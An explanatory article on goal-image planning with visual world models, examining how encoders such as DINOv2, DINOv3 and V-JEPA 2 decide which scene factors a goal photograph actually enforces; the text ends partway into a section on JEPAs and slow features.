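# How a Visual Encoder's Invariances Decide What a Goal Image Requires

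## How a picture of the goal becomes a number to minimise

Goal-image planning sets a task for a robot, or for an agent in a simulator, by showing it a picture of the finished result. If the task is to put a cup back on its shelf, a person photographs the shelf with the cup on it. A neural network, the *encoder*, turns the photograph into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*. A second network, the *predictor*, estimates how the embedding of the current camera image would change if the robot took a given action. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted embedding is closest to the photograph's. The encoder and predictor together make up a *world model*. Nobody has to write a formula that scores success, and a new task needs only a new picture, which is why Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, describe this method as a common way to turn a pretrained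 world model into a controller.

A photograph leaves parts of the goal unspecified. *Rearrangement* (2020), which set out a challenge for robots that must bring a room into a given state, noted that an object outside the frame may end up anywhere outside the frame, and that a picture is a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another. The encoder leaves out more details, and these omissions are harder to notice because the person who sets the goal sees the photograph but not the embedding.

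### The goal distance

Write $o$ for an image and $f$ for the encoder, so that $z = f(o)$ is the image's embedding and $z_g = f(o_g)$ is the *goal embedding*, the embedding of the goal picture $o_g$. The predictor $p$ takes an embedding and an action and returns an estimate of the next embedding. Starting from the current image, $\hat z_0 = f(o_0)$, the planner applies it once per action:

$$\hat z_{t} = p(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

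After $T$ actions it has a predicted final embedding $\hat z_T$, and the plan's cost is the squared distance from there to the goal embedding:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2.$$

The cost is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings. As Hara and Suzuki (2026) stress in *Supervise What Decides Success*, this *goal distance* is the only quantity that ranks one candidate plan above another. Because the planner only compares plans, the scale of the cost doesn't matter, and an encoder whose outputs were all ten times larger would lead to the same choices.

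Many encoders output a grid of vectors, one for each small square (*patch*) of the image. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, use an encoder, I-JEPA, that cuts the image into 256 patches and gives 1,280 numbers for each, and they average the squared differences over all 327,680. The formula treats every one of those numbers alike. Whatever weighting there is comes from the encoder: a change in the scene that moves many numbers a long way is expensive, and a change that moves a few of them slightly is cheap. A cup might cover two patches while the light from a lamp falls on all 256. (This is only a rough guide to their cost, since the encoder mixes information between patches.)

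### DINO-WM, step by step

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a clean version of this recipe that several later studies take as their starting point. Its encoder is DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, in large part by pulling together the embeddings of differently edited copies of the same picture. Zhou and colleagues keep DINOv2 frozen, meaning that they never adjust its weights, because they consider perception a general skill and think relearning it for each environment is wasteful. The encoder turns each camera frame into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, with 384 numbers per patch.

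The predictor is a transformer with about 19 million parameters. It receives the embeddings of the latest frame or the latest three, depending on the environment, with the action attached to every patch vector, and predicts the next grid. It is trained on recordings of actions and the images that followed, without rewards. For example, the data for a maze are 2,000 runs of random movement, and the data for a block-pushing task are 18,500 noisy replays of expert demonstrations. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted grid and DINOv2's embedding of the actual next frame. DINOv2 therefore supplies both the training target and the planning goal, so any property of the scene that doesn't affect its output is missing from both.

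To find a plan, Zhou and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method*, a search by repeated sampling that needs no gradients:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw a batch of action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Run the predictor through each sequence and compute its cost $C$.
4. Keep the few sequences with the lowest cost, and fit a new Gaussian to them (their mean and their spread).
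5. Draw a fresh batch from the new Gaussian, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
6. Carry out the first few actions of the result, take a new image, and start again from step 1.

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran DINO-WM as part of a large comparison. On DINO-WM's original tasks, they used 300 sequences per batch, kept 10 and ran 30 rounds, which comes to 9,000 imagined futures for one plan. The search is slow, and even with 100 sequences and 10 rounds, Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds per plan on one graphics card. Without replanning, however, this search, the cross-entropy method, solved 80% of maze trials, while gradient descent solved 22%. Replanning (step 6) also helps, because a new image corrects the errors that build up in a long prediction. It raised success from 80% to 98%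 in the maze and from 74% to 96% in a two-room environment.

The evaluation covers six simulated environments. In Maze, a ball with inertia has to reach a point. In Wall, a dot has to pass through a door between two rooms. In Reach, a two-jointed arm has to take up a pose, and in Push-T, a small disk pushes a T-shaped block into position. In Rope, a robot arm rearranges a soft rope, and in Granular, it sweeps about a hundred particles into a square. Zhou and colleagues scored the first four by success rate over 50 pairs of start and goal. They scored Rope and Granular on ten cases each by Chamfer distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points lie (lower is better).

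They then trained a new predictor for each of three alternative encoders, all of which give one vector per image. One was DINOv2 again, using the single vector it also outputs to summarise the whole image. The other two were R3M, pretrained on videos of people handling objects, and a ResNet-18 pretrained on labelled photographs.

| Encoder output | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T | Rope (distance) | Granular (distance) |
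|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one vector per patch | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2, one vector per image | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| R3M, one vector per image | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18, one vector per image | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.90 |

The encoders perform about equally well on the maze. On Wall, Reach and Push-T, the patch grid succeeds more often, by a margin large enough to detect with 50 trials. On Rope and Granular, its distance is less than half that of the next-best encoder, though this is weaker evidence because each task has only ten cases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a single vector for the whole image loses the spatial detail that manipulation needs. That is plausible, and the two DINOv2 rows support it, since both come from the same trained network. But replacing the patch grid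 with a single vector changes both what the predictor has to learn and what the goal distance measures, and the success rate alone cannot show which change lowered it.

The absolute figures should be read with some caution. Terver and colleagues retrained DINO-WM and, without replanning, got success rates of 82% on Maze, 64% on Wall and 66% on Push-T, compared with 80%, 74% and 86% in the original without replanning. They also kept 10 sequences per round instead of the original 30, and found that success was very sensitive to such planner settings even when the world model stayed the same.

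In Push-T, a trial counts as a success only if both the block and the pushing disk end up in the right place. In Reach, Zhou and colleagues required the whole arm to match the goal pose, while the usual task requires only the fingertip to match. They present this as extra difficulty. Both criteria also match what a goal picture demands, because the picture shows the disk and the whole arm. For a user who cared only about the block, matching the disk's position would be an unnecessary requirement, and these scores could not show its effect.

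The lowest point of the goal distance fixes which scene counts as finished, but its slope also has to lead the planner there. Planning can fail because of the slope, for reasons that have little to do with what the encoder keeps. Mylonas and Spyropoulos computed the distance for every legal position of a ball in a two-room environment, with both I-JEPA and DINOv2. They found that it can favour positions across the wall from the goal, where the image looks nearly right but the ball still has to go round through the door. Perfect predictions do not fix this. Liu and colleagues give a small example in which the state moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards a goal at $s = 2$. At $s = -1$ the squared distance to the goal is 18, but half a unit further along the route it is about 20.3, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead never moves. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along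 the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that for LeWM, a world model that learns its encoder and predictor together, a small distance reliably means a nearby goal only in a small region around the goal. Better routes can fix a bad slope, but not a lowest point in the wrong place.

### What a goal image asks for

A *scene factor* is any property of a scene that can change separately, such as the position of a cup, the lighting, or a person's posture. The encoder is *exactly invariant* to a factor if $f(o) = f(o')$ for every pair of pictures $o$ and $o'$ of scenes that differ only in that factor. It is *approximately invariant* if $\lVert f(o) - f(o') \rVert^2$ is always small compared with the amounts that other factors add to the goal distance, because that distance is used only to compare plans.

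Any scene whose embedding equals $z_g$ therefore satisfies the goal image, with an objective value of zero. These scenes include the photographed one and every scene that differs from it only in factors to which the encoder is exactly invariant. If no plan reaches zero, the planner chooses the one with the lowest value, and the encoder determines how much each remaining difference counts.

Approximate invariance is easy to find in practice. Terver and colleagues observed a simulated robot arm, planning from vision alone, get near its goal and then oscillate. They attributed this to small movements close to the goal barely changing the embedding. Hara and Suzuki measured something similar with a *probe*, a small model trained on frozen embeddings to test whether one scene factor can be read from them. They used linear regression to predict the position of a robot's hand in a cube-stacking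 task. The median error was 3.1 cm with a small DINOv2, 2.1 cm with a larger one and 4.0 cm with the video encoder V-JEPA 2, while the task allowed the hand to be at most 2 cm off. A probe measures how well a factor can be read from the embedding, but not how much that factor affects the goal distance.

An invented example makes the weighting concrete. A household robot has a goal photograph of a kitchen: the cup in its place, the lamp on, the counter clear and a person standing by the window. The person who took the photograph wants the cup put away. For this robot's encoder, each change from the photograph adds a fixed amount to the squared goal distance:

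| Scene factor | Change from the photograph | Added to the squared goal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 10 cm out of place | 1 |
| Lamp | off instead of on | 4 |
| Counter | one extra bowl | 0.25 |
| Person | fallen instead of standing | 0 |

(Amounts add up this neatly only if the changes move the embedding in perpendicular directions, which real encoders do not promise.)

Suppose the robot has two plans. One puts the cup exactly in its place but accidentally switches off the lamp, for a cost of 4. The other leaves the cup 10 cm out of place with the lamp still on, for a cost of 1. The planner chooses the second, although the first does what the photographer wanted. If the embedding shifts in proportion to the cup's displacement, the squared cost grows with the square of that displacement, so the planner would still choose to keep the lamp on with the cup almost 20 cm out of place.

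The lamp is an *unwanted constraint*, a scene factor that the goal distance penalises although the photographer does not care about it. The extra bowl is another, but it is weak and will rarely affect which plan is chosen unless the plans' costs are otherwise close. The person by the window is a *missing constraint*, a scene factor that the photographer cares about but the goal distance leaves out. If the robot puts the cup away perfectly but knocks the person over, the cost is 0. If it puts the cup away perfectly, harms nobody and leaves a bowl on the counter, the cost is 0.25, so the planner chooses the first outcome. More search or a more accurate predictor would not help, because the cost does not depend on the person's state.

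Whether a constraint is missing or unwanted depends on the user's goal as much as on the encoder. If someone photographed the same kitchen because they wanted the lamp on, the lamp's heavy weight would be useful, and an encoder that ignored lighting would not capture what they wanted.

Researchers hold five main views on which factors an encoder should keep. One approach keeps whatever stays the same when the image is edited, for example by cropping or recolouring, and treats the rest as nuisance. Another keeps what a network can predict about hidden or future input and discards unpredictable detail. A third keeps enough information to reconstruct the image, so it discards little. A fourth keeps the factors that the agent's actions change or that affect its rewards. Sceptics of all four argue that no training rule can pick the right factors without outside information about what people want.

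## Encoders trained to ignore edits to the image

Some changes to a picture leave the things in it unchanged. A kitchen is the same kitchen at noon and under an evening lamp, and cropping the right edge of a photograph does nothing to a cup on the left. One family of encoders uses this kind of knowledge, which people have before any particular task comes up. A designer can turn such changes into automatic edits (*augmentations*), apply them to millions of unlabelled photographs, and train the encoder until a photograph and its edited copy get nearly the same embedding.

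Encoders trained to ignore edits are attractive for goal images because the goal photograph and the robot's camera image are taken at different times and perhaps by different cameras. If a small difference in exposure changed the embedding a lot, the goal distance would rank plans partly by exposure. A distance computed on raw pixels has this fault, because a slightly darker picture differs at every pixel, while a missing cup changes only a few.

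The method also yields robust encoders. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) trained a linear classifier on frozen embeddings and tested it on photographs degraded by effects such as noise, blur and weather. The largest DINOv2 had an error score of 28.2 (lower is better), while a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing pixels, had 61.4. DINOv2 had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 142 million images, while the autoencoder had about 1.3 million. The smallest DINOv2, the size that DINO-WM uses, scored 54.4, so a planner built on it gets much less of this robustness.

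### How DINO trains its encoder

DINOv2 descends from DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. DINO trains two networks of the same design, a *student* and a *teacher*, with different weights. Each consists of an encoder $f$ and a small extra network on top, the *head* $h$. The head converts the embedding into $K$ scores, and a softmax turns those into $K$ positive numbers that add up to 1. For the student and an image $x$,

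$$P_s(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp\big(h_s(f_s(x))^{(i)}/\tau_s\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(h_s(f_s(x))^{(k)}/\tau_s\big)},$$

where a lower temperature $\tau_s$ makes the output more peaked. The teacher's output $P_t$ has the same form. Nobody assigns a meaning to the $K$ outputs. A training step goes like this:

1. Cut two large crops and several small ones from a photograph, and edit each at random.
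2. Run all the crops through the student, and only the large ones through the teacher.
3. Pair each teacher crop $x$ with every other crop $x'$, and add up the cross-entropies $-\sum_i P_t(x)^{(i)} \log P_s(x')^{(i)}$, which are small when the student's output matches the teacher's.
4. Adjust the student's weights to lower the total, leaving the teacher's alone.
5. Move the teacher's weights a tiny step towards the student's, so that the teacher is a running average of past students.

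If both networks gave the same output for every picture, they would match perfectly but be useless, a failure called *collapse*. Caron and colleagues prevent it by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores, which stops a single score from dominating, and by giving the teacher a low temperature, which stops all the scores from becoming equal. Updating the teacher slowly also matters. When they copied the student's weights into it instead, accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes was 0.1%, no better than guessing.

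According to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), a large crop by default covers 32% to 100% of the photograph and a small one 5% to 32%, with eight small crops per photograph. The other edits include colour jitter (a random shift in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue), blur, and solarisation, which inverts the brightest pixels. The recipe also flips some views left to right and turns some grey.

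### Why matching two views removes the edit

Suppose that, for one photograph, the teacher still outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a warm-tinted view and (0.5, 0.5) for a cool-tinted one, and that the two tints are equally likely. The student's view is tinted at random, independently of the teacher's. Cross-entropy against a random target is lowest at the target's average, so the student's best output is (0.7, 0.3) whichever tint it receives. The teacher then drifts towards the student, and its outputs for the two tints become more alike.

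In general, the best student output for a view $x'$ is the average of the teacher's outputs over all the views that could have been paired with it. That average can depend on what $x'$ reveals about the original photograph, but not on the random edit that produced $x'$.

However, training encourages this invariance in $h(f(x))$, while a planner discards the head and uses $f(x)$. The encoder could in principle keep the tint and leave the head to remove it. Some of the invariance does reach the encoder. Caron and colleagues used distances between encoder outputs, after a standard rescaling, to find distorted copies of pictures (blurred, pasted over, or printed and scanned) among 10,000 unrelated ones. DINO scored a mean average precision of 85.5 out of 100, against 82.5 for a network trained specifically to recognise particular objects. Distorted copies therefore usually stay closer to their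 originals than unrelated pictures do. A planner needs finer distinctions, because all the scenes it compares show the same kitchen.

An encoder also can't be completely invariant to crops without collapsing. Suppose two pictures show the same kitchen, one with the cup on the shelf and one with it on the counter. Both contain the same crop of the fridge door, so an encoder that ignored cropping entirely would give both pictures the embedding of that crop. Enough shared crops would link nearly every picture to every other, and nearly all of them would get the same embedding. A working encoder therefore has to be only partly invariant to crops, and the training recipe isn't enough to determine how invariant it is.

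Cropping still strongly favours outputs that identify the scene as a kitchen over outputs that record where the cup stands, because the student has to match the teacher's output for most of the kitchen after seeing perhaps a twentieth of it. This helps classification a good deal. With only the two large crops, Caron and colleagues reached 72.5% on ImageNet after 46 hours of training, and with ten small crops added they reached 74.6% in 24 hours. The same bias hurts planning, and it may partly explain why DINOv2's single vector per image did so much worse than its patch grid in DINO-WM's two-room and block-pushing tasks.

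### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 do for local detail

DINO's loss acts on the vector that summarises the image, and Oquab and colleagues added a loss for the patches. They hide some patches of a crop from the student, give the teacher the complete crop, and train the student to match the teacher's output at each hidden position. Because the two outputs must line up by position, this loss compares a crop with itself and doesn't train the patch vectors to match across two differently tinted views. A tint over the whole crop also shows in the visible patches, so the student can infer it and the patch vectors can keep it.

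Removing the patch loss from DINOv2 lowered its score for labelling every pixel of a scene (mean overlap with the correct regions on the ADE20k benchmark) from 47.1 to 44.2, but only reduced its whole-image classification accuracy from 85.8% to 85.3%. So training shapes the patch grid, which DINO-WM plans with, differently from the summary vector, and findings about one may not hold for the other.

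In long training runs, the whole-image loss, which rewards invariance, can gradually come to dominate the patch loss. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest DINOv2. Its classification kept improving during training, but its pixel labelling got worse after roughly 200,000 steps. Over the same period, the patch vectors became increasingly similar to the summary vector, and a patch came to resemble many irrelevant patches elsewhere in the picture.

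Their remedy, *Gram anchoring*, preserves the pattern of similarities between patches. Let the rows of $X_S$ be the student's patch vectors for one image, scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold the patch vectors from an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, saved while its local detail was still good. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2 ,$$

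the sum of squared differences between two tables, each of which lists the similarity of every pair of patches. Siméoni and colleagues switched it on after a million steps, and pixel labelling recovered within 10,000 more. In their comparison of variants, the ADE20k score rose from 50.3 without the loss to 53.6 with it, and to 55.7 when the earlier checkpoint worked from images at twice the resolution. Classification moved only from 88.2% to 88.0%. The finished model scored 55.9, against 49.5 for DINOv2, although size and training data account for some of that gap.

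Sharper patches should make a goal distance more sensitive to a cup that has moved a few centimetres. But the Gram anchoring loss fixes which patches of a picture resemble each other, and it doesn't directly limit how far a change in the whole picture moves them all. If dimmer light turned every patch vector through the same rotation, the table of similarities would not change and the loss would be zero. The goal distance could still be large, because a rotation that turns each unit vector by 90 degrees adds 2 per patch, or 512 over 256 patches.

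### What the edits define as content

The argument so far is informal. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a precise version. They describe a picture as $x = r(c, s)$, where $r$ is a rendering function, $c$ is a list of factors that the edits never change (*content*) and $s$ is a list of factors that they may change (*style*). An edited copy is $\tilde x = r(c, \tilde s)$. The encoder outputs as many numbers as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

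$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(f(x)).$$

The first term pulls the two copies together. The second, $H$, is the entropy of the embeddings, which is larger when they spread more evenly over the available space, so it prevents collapse. The theorem says that any smooth encoder that minimises this total keeps all of the content and none of the style, in the sense that $f(x) = k(c)$ for some invertible function $k$. It assumes that:

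- the rendering function is smooth and invertible, so that every factor can be recovered from the picture;
- the factors have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere;
- no edit changes the content;
- every style factor has some chance of changing, and its new values spread over a whole neighbourhood of the old one.

The proof uses the fact that, on a space of numbers between 0 and 1, entropy is at most 0, and only an even spread reaches 0. The total therefore cannot be negative. An encoder that extracts the content and spreads it evenly reaches 0, so every minimiser must too, which requires a perfect match between copies and an even spread. Such an encoder cannot depend on style, because some edits would then change its output and break the match. It must also keep all the content, because otherwise its outputs could not fill the space evenly.

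The theorem allows content and style to be correlated, which makes it more realistic than older theorems that needed independent factors. Other conditions fail in practice, since a crop can remove an object and a person behind a door cannot be recovered from the picture. In a simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues also found that an encoder with more outputs than content factors used the spare ones to encode style, which raises entropy. DINOv2 has at least 384 outputs for every patch. They left open whether the result extends to methods with a slow-moving teacher like DINO's. DINOv2 comes somewhat closer to the theorem's conditions because Oquab and colleagues added a term, derived from a standard estimator of entropy, that pushes each image's summary vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch.

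For goal images, the most useful part of the theorem is its definition of content as whatever the edits leave unchanged, whether or not people consider it important. An engineer who adds colour jitter makes colour count as style for everyone who later uses the encoder. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the same point and urge particular care in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging.

They then tested what common edits do in practice. They rendered images of seven kinds of object (a teapot, a hare, a dragon and so on) under a coloured spotlight, so that they knew the true value of every factor. They trained a small network with each set of edits and used probes to read the factors back from the embedding. A score of 1 means the probe recovered the factor perfectly, and guessing the object's class at random would score about 0.14.

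| Edits used in training | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

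Each edit mostly removes what one would expect, so colour distortion removes hue and crops remove position. The effects of combined edits are harder to predict. With small crops alone, the network matched views by background colour and learned nothing else. Once colour distortion made that shortcut useless, the network learned the object's class perfectly, and positions became readable again even though the crops were the same. A list of edits is therefore a poor guide to which factors an embedding keeps, except for the factors that an edit scrambles directly. In the last row, for example, the embedding keeps the spotlight's position but not its colour.

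A probe can recover style from an encoder's output even if the encoder keeps only content, because content may partly predict style. In simulations where content and style were independent, a probe recovered almost none of the style (0.07). Where content partly determined style, the score was 0.80.

### Tasks that need the discarded factor

Hand-chosen invariances can discard information that a task needs. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that an encoder trained to ignore colour will struggle to tell a red car from a yellow one, and that colour matters a great deal for identifying birds. Its most direct test of the effect used rotation. The researchers trained a network on about 125,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes with MoCo, a method that pulls edited copies of a picture together and pushes different pictures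 apart. They then used a linear classifier to predict which of four angles a picture had been turned by. It was right 61.1% of the time when the training edits did not include random rotation and 43.3% when they did, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifier read the encoder's output from before the head, so the head was not the only part of the network discarding rotation.

Xiao and colleagues instead give the network several heads. One head learns to ignore every edit, and each of the others learns to ignore all edits but one. The colour head, for instance, learns to treat a recoloured copy of a picture as a different picture, so the shared encoder has to keep colour. With heads for colour and rotation, accuracy at identifying species on the iNaturalist benchmark rose from 36.2% to 44.0%, while accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes fell from 81.0% to 79.2%. The gain comes from both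 heads together, so it doesn't measure the effect of the colour head alone. A planner could leave the colour head's output out of the goal distance when colour is irrelevant and include it when the user wants the red cup, though Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

Encoders may not need to be trained to ignore edits. Editing the training images gives the network more varied pictures, and the training objective also pushes it to represent two differently edited copies of an image the same way. Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) separated these effects by training DINOv2 without enforcing invariance to the edits, and they argue that edits help mainly by increasing the number of training samples. If they are right, an encoder could be just as good without being trained to ignore colour, and a designer who wants a colour-aware goal distance would lose little.

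Xiao and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale, with a less encouraging result. They gave both copies of a picture the same random rotation, so training did not push the network to ignore rotation. The rotation classifier still reached only 45.5%, and accuracy on the 100 classes dropped to 78.1%. This is odd, since a shared rotation should have helped the network match the copies. One experiment on 125,000 pictures is weak evidence about a model trained on 142 million, so the newer result deserves more weight for encoders of DINOv2's size. However, the newer result applies to encoders people could train, while planners like DINO-WM use a frozen DINOv2 trained with the ordinary recipe.

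### Light and colour in a goal image

Colour jitter draws one random colour transformation $T$ and applies it to every pixel of a view, so the colour $I(u)$ at pixel $u$ becomes $T(I(u))$. A different camera exposure, an overcast sky, or a warmer bulb as the only light in the room has roughly the same effect. Blur resembles a lens slightly out of focus, and greyscale resembles a black-and-white camera. A DINO-style encoder is trained to ignore these edits, so the real changes that resemble them should add relatively little to the goal distance. They should add more through the patch grid than through the summary vector if the reasoning about the patch loss is right.

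Other changes in lighting don't match any of the edits. Switching off a lamp darkens one end of the counter more than the other, moving it shifts the shadows, and opening a blind puts a bright stripe on the floor. Each of these changes depends on $u$, so no single $T$ reproduces it. Training never treats two such pictures as the same, so an encoder can ignore a cloudy day and still treat an unlit lamp as a large departure from the goal. This is one way the lamp in the earlier kitchen example can become an unwanted constraint.

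A single object changing colour is a similar case. Tinting the whole kitchen mostly preserves the cup's colour relative to its surroundings, but replacing a red cup with a blue one changes it. Colour jitter on a full view never trains the encoder to treat the kitchen with the red cup and the kitchen with the blue cup as equal, which is a reason to hope that the encoder keeps the cup's colour.

Two of the edits, random tinting and greyscale, work against that hope. A small crop may contain almost nothing but the cup, and a random tint on that crop looks much like a cup of a different colour. This happens more often when the object fills more of the frame. Greyscale removes colour entirely, so if the red cup and the blue cup are equally bright, the two kitchens become identical pictures. An encoder that ignored greyscale completely would have to give each kitchen the same embedding as its grey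 version, which would make the two goals indistinguishable. DINO's loss encourages this but doesn't enforce it, since the student usually sees colour and can lower its loss by using it. How close the encoder gets to ignoring colour has to be measured, and the answer may differ between the summary vector and the patch grid.

If someone photographed the red cup because the blue one belongs to somebody else, an encoder that responds weakly to colour would not enforce that choice, and they could not tell this from the photograph.

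## Encoders trained to predict their own future embeddings

To train an encoder on edited pictures, a designer must list in advance the changes that don't matter. Video provides pairs of pictures without such a list. Two frames a quarter of a second apart might show the same room, with real differences such as a moved hand or a shifted shadow. An engineer can train an encoder so that the embedding of one frame helps predict the embedding of the next. Yann LeCun set out this design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and called it a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). What such an encoder ignores depends on the training loss and the videos, and researchers still disagree about which scene factors the embeddings preserve.

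### The case for dropping unpredictable detail

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) explains that a network can learn to predict the path of a moving object, but not the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A network that generates video has to draw the blades anyway, and its training loss penalizes errors in every pixel of them.

Suppose that grass covers 10,000 pixels of a clip and a ball covers 100, with the same average error per pixel. Cutting the error on the grass by 1% lowers the loss as much as predicting the ball perfectly, so a network of limited size will spend much of its capacity on grass. A JEPA can avoid this because its target is the encoder's own output. The encoder can remove the error on the blades of grass by leaving them out of the embedding.

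This looks right for goal images too. A goal photograph taken beside a window records one arrangement of leaves, and no plan can reproduce it. If the encoder encoded the leaves, they would add about the same amount to the cost of every plan. That would be harmless until a plan hid the leaves by moving the robot's arm in front of the window. But grass and leaves are both unpredictable and unimportant, so these examples don't show what happens to scene factors that are unpredictable and important.

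### The loss and three ways to use it

In the notation used so far, with encoder $f$ and predictor $p$, the basic JEPA loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(f(o_t)) - f(o_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \lambda\,R(f(o_t)).$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next embedding. Collapse would bring this error to zero, so the second term, $R$, penalises embeddings that bunch together, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

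I-JEPA, the image encoder that Mylonas and Spyropoulos planned with, applies the idea to single photographs. Its training hides some patches and predicts their embeddings from the visible ones. V-JEPA 2 does the same with video. Starting from a clip $y$, training removes some patches to get $x$ and minimises

$$\lVert p(\Delta, f(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar f(y))\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\Delta$ marks the missing positions and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute differences. The target encoder $\bar f$ is a running average of past versions of $f$, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training never adjusts the target to make it easier to hit. These two devices stand in for $R$, much as DINO's slow-moving teacher does. The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder has about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video.

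The running average works in practice but is hard to analyse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that training with one does not in general minimise any well-defined objective. Theorems about the loss $\mathcal{L}$ therefore apply to V-JEPA 2 only by analogy.

Their own model, LeWorldModel (LeWM), follows $\mathcal{L}$ closely. Its encoder turns each frame into a single vector of 192 numbers, its predictor also receives the action, and both learn together from recordings of one environment. For $R$ they use SIGReg, which projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve in each direction. Embeddings that follow a bell curve in every direction must spread evenly around the whole space, so they cannot collapse.

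LeWM has 15 million parameters, trains in a few hours on one graphics card and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target pose, but slightly worse at moving a cube. It also did worse in the simplest test, a dot moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the embeddings of a scene where so few things vary cannot easily follow a 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

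They also measured the model's surprise, defined as the error between predicted and actual embeddings. The error rose sharply in all three environments when an object jumped to a random place, but it rose less when an object suddenly changed colour, and that rise was not statistically significant. A goal distance computed with such an encoder might therefore increase very little when a block is the wrong colour.

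### Planning to a goal image on real robots

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators. The main practical test of a predictive embedding is V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video from Droid, a public dataset of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The training used no rewards, task descriptions or records of which attempts succeeded.

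The encoder turns each frame into a 16 × 16 grid of patches with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 in all. The predictor also receives seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the action, which is the change in those numbers. Its loss adds the error of one-step predictions to the error of a two-step prediction, in which the model's first output becomes part of its next input.

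Planning uses the cross-entropy method, as in DINO-WM, but with a different goal distance:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g\rVert_1 .$$

V-JEPA 2-AC's goal distance adds absolute differences between embeddings, while DINO-WM's adds squared ones. Small changes spread over the whole picture would therefore count relatively more in V-JEPA 2-AC's distance, even if the two encoders had the same invariances. Suppose a simplified embedding has one number for each of 256 patches, and a lamp shifts all of them by 0.1 while a misplaced cup shifts two of them by 5. The lamp then adds 2.56 to the squared distance and the cup adds 50, but under the absolute distance the lamp adds 25.6 and the cup adds 10.

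Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, without collecting new training data there. Each setup used one uncalibrated, low-resolution camera. The planner replanned after every action, and each movement was limited to about 13 cm. In three tests where the arm only had to reach the position shown in the goal image, it came within 4 cm of the target, and the distance shrank at every step. For one of these tasks, they plotted the value the planner minimizes across different movements. It was lowest near the correct movement and varied fairly smoothly.

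The robots also grasped objects, carried them and put them down somewhere else. One photograph was not enough for this task, so the researchers supplied three, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished scene. The planner used each in turn as the goal, for a fixed 4, 10 and 4 steps.

These trials are good evidence that a distance between predicted embeddings can guide a real arm in a room it has never seen. They are weaker evidence about what else in the goal image affects that distance. Success required the distance to depend on the arm and the object. But if the goal image and the live camera image share the same walls, lighting and clutter, those features add nothing to the distance, however heavily the encoder weights them. The encoder was also frozen before the robot data came in, so the robot's actions had no influence on what information it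 kept.

### Why a fixed background displaces a moving object

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) gave the first clear warning about which information this kind of training preserves. According to *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026), the 2022 paper found that a JEPA represented a moving object better when the background changed randomly every frame than when it stayed fixed for a whole sequence, even though a fixed background might seem easier to ignore.

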